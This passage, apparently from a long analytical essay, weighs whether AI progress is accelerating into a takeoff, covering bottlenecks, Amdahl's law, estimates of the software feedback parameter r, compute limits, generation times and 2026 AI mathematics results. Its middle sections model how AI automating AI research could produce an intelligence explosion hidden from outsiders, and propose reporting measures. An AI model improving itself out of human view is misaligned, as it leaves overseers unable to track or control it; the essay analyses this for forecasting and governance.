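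Measured productivity can even fall at first when firms adopt a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the economy. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Firms that adopt the technology have to retrain staff and redesign their work. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making products to planning the new system. Their planning is valuable, but the statistics mostly leave it out, so the firm seems to make 5 percent less with the same staff. Years later the new system raises output, and measured productivity rises faster than the firm's true efficiency because the earlier investment was mostly not counted.

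The J-curve is an argument about economic statistics, and it explains a low number of discoveries less well. A laboratory that retrains its staff may publish fewer results for a year or two, but a theorem counts as a discovery as soon as someone proves it. A long dip in the number of discoveries would need a different explanation.

AI is also spreading much faster than electric motors did. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Narayanan would reply that sales only measure adoption. He distinguishes adopting a tool, which can be quick, from reorganising work around it, which he thinks takes decades and has hardly begun even in software. There is little direct evidence so far on how long that reorganisation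 takes with AI, and electric motors are only one case, from a century ago, so they cannot settle the question.

### Bottlenecks as a delay

People who accept all of this still disagree about what comes next. Some expect bottlenecks to delay a great acceleration by a few years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, predicted that AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and numerous enough to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

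He rejects the idea that such systems would transform the world in days. He suggests studying the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. In biology, he expects poor data, the complexity of living things and the slowness of the physical world to limit these returns. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and experiments on people can take years.

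His forecast still requires biology to go ten times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that is impossible if more than a tenth of the work continues at its old speed, and in the drug programme above, four fifths of the work does. Amodei therefore has to show that the law fits biology poorly, and he gives two main reasons.

One of his arguments is that progress depends on a few discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the progress in the field. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years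 to see that it could edit genes. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

His other reason is that the slow steps can get faster. Amodei argues that clinical trials are long largely because most new drugs barely work, and only a huge trial can detect a small benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. Better drugs would need smaller and quicker trials, and better laboratory models of disease could replace some trials altogether. He still doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

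The argument about discoveries is the stronger of the two, because the history of CRISPR suggests that somebody could have had the idea sooner. But that history is selective. Nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory, so it is hard to say how much time better thinking would have saved. The vaccine is also a special case, because infections were common enough for the trials to count cases within months, and governments treated approval as an emergency. Even if a drug prevented Alzheimer's disease perfectly, trials could take years to show it.

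A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for the whole 5 to 10 years. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to the essay, where he says that AI probably will build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

Amodei has repeated the forecast throughout 2026. In the Patel interview, he said nobody yet had the country of geniuses and gave about even odds that it would arrive within one to two years, perhaps three. In July, he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around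 science. In August, he said he expected early signs of progress in the coming months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

The best candidate so far for such a sign came in September. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei's argument relies on tools of this kind, so the discovery is more relevant than a promising drug would be. But it is a single case, and biologists have not yet shown that the mechanism is useful.

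Anthropic has also been working on some of the slow steps. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that analyse and annotate data and coordinate research, tasks that can make projects take years. In terms of Amdahl's law, this adds office work to the part of research that AI can speed up, but it doesn't shorten the time cells take to grow.

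In November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei said in a video for investors that AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out that the 2024 essay made the timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI. Without that condition, the forecast has a deadline of November 2036. Amodei has an obvious interest in sounding optimistic to investors, but giving a date also makes it easier to hold him to the forecast.

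### Bottlenecks that last for decades

The other camp expects bottlenecks to prevent any sudden acceleration. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In the July keynote, Narayanan compared AI to the industrial revolution in importance. He would therefore accept that AI is transformative in the long run, and he disagrees with Amodei mainly about speed.

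The difference in speed is enough to determine whether people would call the change a takeoff. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 50 percent, the figure in the weak-link table for perfect automation of cognitive work at σ = 0.5. That gain would add more than 14 percentage points to annual growth if it were spread over three years, but only about 1.4 points if it were spread over thirty. The slower gain would make for a very good generation economically, but it would not be a break with everything that came before.

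Narayanan's main example is software. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it to users, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI has sped up only the coding, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work, and the other two parts may even be growing. If coding is a third of the work, making it instant would make a software project at most 1.5 times faster. Demirer and colleagues found a 1.3-fold rise in releases among GitHub developers, which is within that limit. This supports Narayanan's view but doesn't settle the question, because releases are a rough measure of finished work.

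He also argues that AI is less dependable than its test scores suggest. His group measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability, which includes giving the same result each time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is much more useful if people know in advance which tasks those are. This is a limitation of the models themselves, so better models could remove it fairly quickly.

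Other barriers lie outside the laboratory. Professions rely on unwritten knowledge, and regulation often forbids productive uses of AI. Narayanan says that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Some goals are out of reach for any intelligence. An exact weather forecast a year ahead, for example, is impossible because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow too fast. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI's effects would unfold over decades rather than months or years.

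Narayanan and Kapoor published several more essays in 2026, listed in their *At a glance*. One, from June, argues that AI has not replaced software engineers and will not. Another, from August, concludes from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. That conclusion bears on Narayanan's framework, which he said in the keynote holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that even this would quickly remove the barriers outside the laboratory.

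Narayanan said in July that language models were nowhere near the great moments of human invention, in which someone connects two fields that had seemed unrelated, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. In November, as Sloan noted, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of AI, which is hard to call a narrow counterexample. Narayanan therefore seems to have overestimated how far AI lags behind human creativity, at least in mathematics. The proof doesn't undermine the argument about bottlenecks, because mathematical proofs don't require steps such as clinical trials.

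### Whether anything could refute the view

The view that inventions lag behind intelligence is not much use if it can explain away every missing invention. Its defenders could blame trials for a lack of new drugs, and factories or regulators for a lack of new machines. In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related complaint about people who doubt AI's abilities. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) accuses them of a shell game in which they respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever doubted it, then name a later feat that would really change their minds. Anyone who blames bottlenecks for missing inventions could do the same.

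Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, nearly concede the point. They write that rival worldviews can each seem tautological to those who hold them, and that nobody should have moved towards their view just because GPT-5 was disappointing. They are right that a single model release proves little about what will happen over decades, but that doesn't tell us what evidence would change their minds.

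Patel makes a sharper version of the objection, aimed at slow adoption in particular. In his interview with Amodei, he called diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy, an excuse people use when a model cannot do the job. He argued that AI should be easier to adopt than new employees, whom firms hire all the time even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI system can read a company's entire records in minutes, and a firm that finds a good one can copy it. Patel argues that firms still pay people more than $50 trillion a year probably because AI cannot yet replace them. Amodei answered that large companies need time for legal review, security checks and training, and that AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast".

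Patel has the stronger argument about office work, since a few months of legal review cannot explain why a firm would go without a much cheaper and better worker for years. But his argument does not apply to physical delays. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however capable the AI is. Bottleneck arguments are therefore more convincing when they are based on a specific step of known length than when they are based on the general slowness of institutions.

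The main reply to the charge that this view is untestable is that, if bottlenecks cause the lag, AI should transform some fields before others. Fields where people can test a proposed result quickly and cheaply, such as mathematics with a proof checker, should come first, and medicine and heavy industry much later. Mukunda makes this case in The Korea Times, naming coding, mathematics and weather forecasting as fields with fast feedback and clear right answers. He wrote after the breakthroughs in mathematics, so he deserves little credit for foresight. Narayanan and Amodei had both said earlier in 2026 that AI would do best on tasks with verifiable answers, but its strength in mathematics and code was already clear by then.

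The fact that mathematics changed before medicine is some evidence for the bottleneck view, since a flood of new medicines first would have been strong evidence against it. But the order could also have arisen because companies train models on problems that a computer can mark automatically, and the models may be worse at everything else. In that case, medicine would be held up by the limits of AI as well as by trials. Steps in medical research that are almost entirely thinking, such as choosing which protein a drug should target, could help distinguish the two explanations. If AI is already powerful and only the trials are slow, its choices should do clearly better in laboratory tests than those of experienced scientists.

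Bottlenecks also imply upper limits, which are easier to disprove. If the steps other than thinking take eight years, no ordinary drug programme should finish in three. As AI does more of the thinking, demand for the remaining steps should also rise, so trial places, laboratory time and specialised equipment should become more expensive and have longer queues. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates and trials became neither more expensive nor harder to book, trials would not be the bottleneck.

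Amodei and Narayanan differ most clearly over those limits. Amodei expects the slow steps to become shorter within a few years of powerful AI, as better drugs and laboratory models make long trials unnecessary. If Narayanan is right, the typical time from discovery to approval will stay near 10 to 15 years well into the 2030s, with a growing backlog of drug candidates.

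## The view that a takeoff would begin inside AI research

Amodei and Narayanan disagree about how soon AI will speed up medicine and industry. Other researchers would look for the start of a takeoff in AI research instead. They expect AI to speed up that research first, while most other fields carry on much as before. Those fields would then speed up quite suddenly once companies released the far more capable systems this research produced.

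Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons to expect a takeoff to begin in AI research. People do this research almost entirely on computers, and many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies have unmatched data on their own work, and automating it would put them ahead of their rivals. They can also use better software for further research almost at once, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. The co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work firsthand but also have a commercial interest in public expectations of how powerful AI will become.

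The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress gets faster and faster because AI is improving AI software, while the number of chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, training data and the tools around a model.

The first effect would be a much larger research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Progress would speed up by less than the staff grew, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's rough guess is that software efficiency might double every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote *Will AI R&D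 Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Progress might or might not keep accelerating after that.

### How the loop could accelerate or fade

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with an example. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If ideas have become so hard to find that the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up.

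The parameter r puts this into one number. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far. To double quality, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of quality also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling therefore takes

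2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+e), this corresponds to e = 1 − 1/r, so r above 1 means e above 0, the condition for a singularity.

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. With r = 0.8, each takes 119 percent as long, and progress fades. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, the totals are:

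| Doublings | Improvement in software | Months needed, r = 1.2 | Months needed, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 8.3 | 163.8 |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity a little after nine months, while the fading one needs more than 13 years for its first 20 doublings. But the two are fairly close for the first few months, and even the fading one reaches a 32-fold improvement in just over seven months. In those early months, the speed of progress when the loop starts matters more than whether r is above 1.

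### Estimating r from human research

Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research, so Eth and Davidson estimated it from the history of human research. They divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which they usually measured by the number of researchers. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
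|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson trusted the image recognition figure most, though it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures how efficiently people can train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the system runs. They raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the efficiency figures leave out new abilities and some other improvements. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the AI researchers in this scenario would not.

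An r above 1 is consistent with the finding of Bloom and colleagues that research productivity keeps falling, because r can be well above 1 while each doubling takes more work than the last. Each doubling of chip density, for example, needed 14 percent more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 5.

Other estimates also tend to be slightly above 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson co-wrote their overview, so it is not an independent check on his earlier work.

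Ho and Whitfill think the data are too weak to settle the matter. For language models, they measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from computer vision. They also measured it by OpenAI's staff and computing power, which leaves out the academic research that OpenAI built on. Their ranges include values above and below 1, so the evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a fade.

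Ho has since found reasons both to raise and to lower the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he raises his best guess for the speed of software progress from about threefold a year to tenfold, which by itself would roughly double r. But he points to experiments suggesting that much of this progress came from using a few ideas in ever larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. If gains of this kind explain most of the progress, research contributed less to it, and r is lower than it seems.

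Those experiments were tiny by the standards of commercial models, and applying their results at full size requires a large extrapolation. Ho also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data, and that such improvements might continue without more chips. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out.

### Experiments need scarce computing power

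The most serious objection is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant AI researchers without chips to test their ideas would mostly have to wait. The weak-link formula for the economy gives a rough estimate of this limit if the two inputs are thinking and computing power. Suppose each counts for half and the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, a value economists have estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Unlimited thinking would then make AI progress only five or six times faster.

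In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson notes that estimates from other industries imply that compute would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times today's speed. He thinks most of these estimates are too low for AI, because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also describe firms that hire more workers of the same kind, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a small survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

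His best reply is that if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. A sceptic might object that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Software progress over the past decade counts against this objection, because it did not slow down even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, which left researchers able to run fewer experiments of that size.

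This is a good argument against the idea that progress needs a steady supply of near-full-size experiments. It is weaker if Ho is right about scale, because much of the progress may have come from the growth of training runs, which would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. The evidence on how much researchers can learn from small experiments is also mixed. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

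The objection is strong enough to reverse the forecast. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, fixing the supply of chips cuts r to a third of its value. Even their highest central estimate, 1.9, would then fall to about 0.6, so each doubling would take roughly one and a half times as long as the last.

The two sides' odds are closer than this suggests. Davidson puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain within a year, without more chips, at 10 to 40 percent. Ho gives about 15 percent for software progress of that size. They therefore disagree mostly about how to read poor data. Chan and colleagues say that much of the information that would improve the data, such as how AI companies divide their spending between people and computing, is available only to those companies.

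### Research taste

AI might also learn to do most of a researcher's work but not the most important part. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, argues that once AI does all the coding, the main constraint will probably be research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. If the post is right, large gains from AI coding tools are weak evidence about r.

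When chips are scarce, good judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable. A company that has enough chips for only a hundred large experiments needs to choose them well, and a million AI researchers with poor judgement would mostly add bad proposals. If people still had to make these choices, and doing so took a tenth of a project's current time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to ten times, however fast AI did the rest.

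There is some evidence that AI can acquire research taste. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases did better than human experts. This is only part of the skill, because somebody had already thought of both ideas and results on standard tests arrive quickly, whereas a researcher who starts a new line of work may wait years to learn whether it was worthwhile. Nobody has good data on which parts of AI research will stay hard to automate.

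### Slower loops, and the time each one takes

If the software loop is too weak, AI could still accelerate its own progress through chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops and gives very rough odds that each would accelerate by itself once AI had taken over the work.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
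|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5-fold |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first and factory work last. The loops would then add to one another, so Forethought's odds of acceleration rise to 75 percent for the first two together and 90 percent for all three. The chip production loop has the best odds because once robots can build robots and factories, they can double their number without any new ideas. These odds leave out regulation, war and other ways people might slow things down.

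The slower loops would also be easier to observe. A company can improve its software in private, but it can hardly hide many new chip factories staffed by robots. If the software loop is weak and a takeoff depends on factories, then watching physical industry is a reasonable way to test for one.

The delays in the table also matter because the formula with r treats progress as continuous, but companies have to finish one system before it can help build the next. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he proves that a true singularity requires this time to shrink quickly towards zero.

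If each round of AI improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, even if every round makes AI a thousand times better. If instead the first round takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and adding the same small amount in each would be enough for a singularity.

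This makes the r = 1.2 example look less realistic. It has 20 doublings in 8.3 months, but a company could finish only two consecutive three-month training runs in that time. Most of the million-fold improvement would have to come from quicker changes, such as adjusting an existing model, or from shorter runs. Eth and Davidson think either route might work. They suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the length of a run to a third and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way, but thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero.

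Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, continue at that pace for a while and eventually level off. This would be a takeoff without a singularity, and he does not find it reassuring. Even at a constant ten times its old speed, AI research would produce a decade of progress every year.

His result also limits what anyone can learn from a few months of data. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times as high, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the curve's whole future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm one or rule it out.

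### Quiet industries and secret progress

If a takeoff would start inside AI companies, a lack of change in other industries is weak evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a takeoff has begun, and a 90 percent chance that other industries would still look unchanged if it had. Seeing no change in those industries should lower their estimate that a takeoff has begun only to 47 percent.

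A takeoff inside AI research could explain a lack of acceleration in other industries only for a limited time. If AI took over AI research and the loop ran as fast as its advocates think possible, much better systems should exist within a year or two. Suppose there were then only a 20 percent chance that other industries would still show no acceleration. Seeing none would lower an even chance that such a takeoff had begun to 17 percent. Clinical trials could delay acceleration in medicine for longer, but office work and ordinary software would have to show it sooner.

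It would be hard to tell when such a takeoff had begun. Companies use their strongest systems internally before they sell them, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws either do not properly cover this use of AI or do not specify what companies must report. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting close.

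Some useful signs would be hard to hide completely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, including the number of researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how much of the budget goes to computing rather than people. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. A company whose research sped up while its staff and computing power stayed the same would be a striking case. Ord adds that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

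The January 2026 post is unusually specific about what would make its author expect a software-only takeoff. The most direct sign would be AI software improving at an increasing rate, but a growing supply of chips could produce the same pattern. The author therefore lists observations that would help separate the two explanations, or that bear on the other objections.

| Question | Observation | Strength as evidence |
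|---|---|---|
| Does research effort compound? | Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies get close to their limit | Strong |
| | Randomised trials or similar studies find compounding gains from research labour | Strong |
| | Companies with less computing power keep making up for it with talent | Medium |
| | AI coding tools bring large gains, for example in companies' internal evaluations or in the growth of start-ups | Weaker |
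| How much computing power do experiments need? | Academics with few chips, or Chinese companies under export restrictions, keep making large contributions | Strong |
| | Methods from small experiments also work at large scale | Strong |
| | Conceptual or mathematical work proves especially useful | Weak |
| Will ideas run out? | Software progress hardly slows in the next few years, and major new designs arrive as often as before | Fairly weak |
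| | Advances in statistics, neuroscience or mathematics carry over to AI | Fairly weak |
| | Research on the brain or elsewhere shows that much better learning methods exist | Fairly weak |

Apart from the growth of start-ups, everything on the list concerns AI research or fields that feed into it. The list doesn't include new drugs, materials or economic growth. Most of the items would show that a takeoff is possible rather than that one has started. The first item is probably the most useful, because outsiders can follow both chip sales and the quality of released models. It would still be an imperfect test, because factories working at full capacity add to the world's stock of chips every month.

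The author expected some evidence within a year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030. A commenter replied that the evidence might never decisively rule out an explosion. An explosion could depend on a mental ability that people have never been able to scale up and AI does not yet have, in which case studying human researchers would reveal little about it. If a new generation of AI failed to set off an explosion, we would then learn only that this generation was not good enough. The author answered that early AI researchers will probably work much as people do, so weak returns to human research should still lower expectations of an explosion. That seems right for the first stage of a takeoff, when estimates of r are most relevant.

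## The view that the acceleration has begun, and the case from mathematics

Others think the acceleration has already begun. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Part of his evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before, though METR's first trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own productivity. But he also expected AI systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, a prediction that others could check.

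The economics blogger Noah Smith claims more about AI's abilities and less about its results. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, apparently written before the breakthroughs of summer 2026, he argues that AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human-level reasoning with a computer's speed and memory. He expected it to do especially well on neglected problems, because mathematicians have little time and prefer problems that interest them or could make them famous, whereas an AI system can work through a thousand dull ones. But he wrote that it was "not clear yet" whether AI was already supercharging science. The number of publications had risen steeply, but many of the extra ones were poor. He expected the answer to be clear in a few months, or certainly in a few years.

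In mathematics it took only months, and the results went well beyond dull problems.

### From one conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and an online list of them shows roughly how fast they were being solved earlier. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of these changes came from rediscovering old solutions. Smith cites a count of about 100 more that AI tools had helped to settle since October, though mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

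The first result to attract wide attention was an OpenAI model's disproof of the 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the disproof to May 20, 2026. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

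On July 19, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials changes all volumes by the same factor, another polynomial map can always undo it. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Tim Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, singled out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). One was the first example of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic structure that finite permutations cannot approximate. The other was about colouring the lines that join every pair of points in a set. With a fixed number of colours, enough points force a triangle of a single colour, and the model proved that the number of points needed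 grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this second problem solved in his lifetime.

Even so, Gowers doubted that the models were better than people at every part of mathematics. He argued that if they were, their speed would already have produced far more results. That was a reasonable inference in August, but the number of results rose sharply eight weeks later.

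On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hours before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that the pair had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having any access to their work. The dispute matters for judging what AI can do alone, because finding a promising approach may be the hardest part of solving such a problem.

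OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and, on October 6, published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of related problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

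The most famous result in the release, which did not come from the standard procedure, concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts every one of them at exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin, narrowing slivers at the edges of that range. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the new proof excludes everything above 7/8 and, by symmetry, everything below 1/8. This means the usual estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). The proof fell far short of the full hypothesis, which would lower that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, the two limits are about 10^21 and 10^12.

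Mathematicians disagreed about how original the work was. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two almost unrelated problems both used a favourite trick of his, which he had used in a paper on curvature. So by October, AI could do something like the linking of unrelated fields that Narayanan had found missing in July.

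Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, six months to the day after the unit distance result. He worked on it with Anthropic's Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was valid. Alpöge says in the announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him.

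Few people had expected it so soon. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao's broader forecast was more accurate. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he predicted in 2025 that AI would work through thousands of conjectures within a few years, a few of them high-profile.

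The hypothesis may also have been closer to being proved than people thought. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, although it still had gaps in November. If he closes them, AI will have brought the proof forward by perhaps a few years rather than decades.

### How sudden the break was

Every decade has famous results, so a list of them is a poor measure of pace. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts how many of the top hundred have been solved and when. In the six months before December 2026, 32 were solved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

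Solving 32 problems in six months is an annual pace of 64, or 16 times the record. If at most 31 of these problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, the average was below one a year, and the recent pace is about 70 times that average.

Some of that gap comes from choosing the six months after seeing the results. A stricter comparison is between the best half-year with AI and the best half-year without it. Even if all four solutions of the record year had come in the same six months, the recent half-year would still have produced eight times as many.

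Another limit of the ranking is that mentions measure fame, which is only a rough guide to importance. AI companies have pursued famous problems partly because solving them makes news. The ranking may also understate past progress, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions than one that stayed open until 2026. Some early successes could therefore be missing from the top hundred. But this could explain the whole gap only if the ranking were missing more than 2,000 equally famous problems solved between 1992 and 2025, which is implausible.

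A second ranking, made by a quite different method, also shows a large jump. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release alone covered 90 of the 500 problems, or 18 percent, in one day. ProofAtlas warns that the list reflects the models' judgement rather than a consensus of experts.

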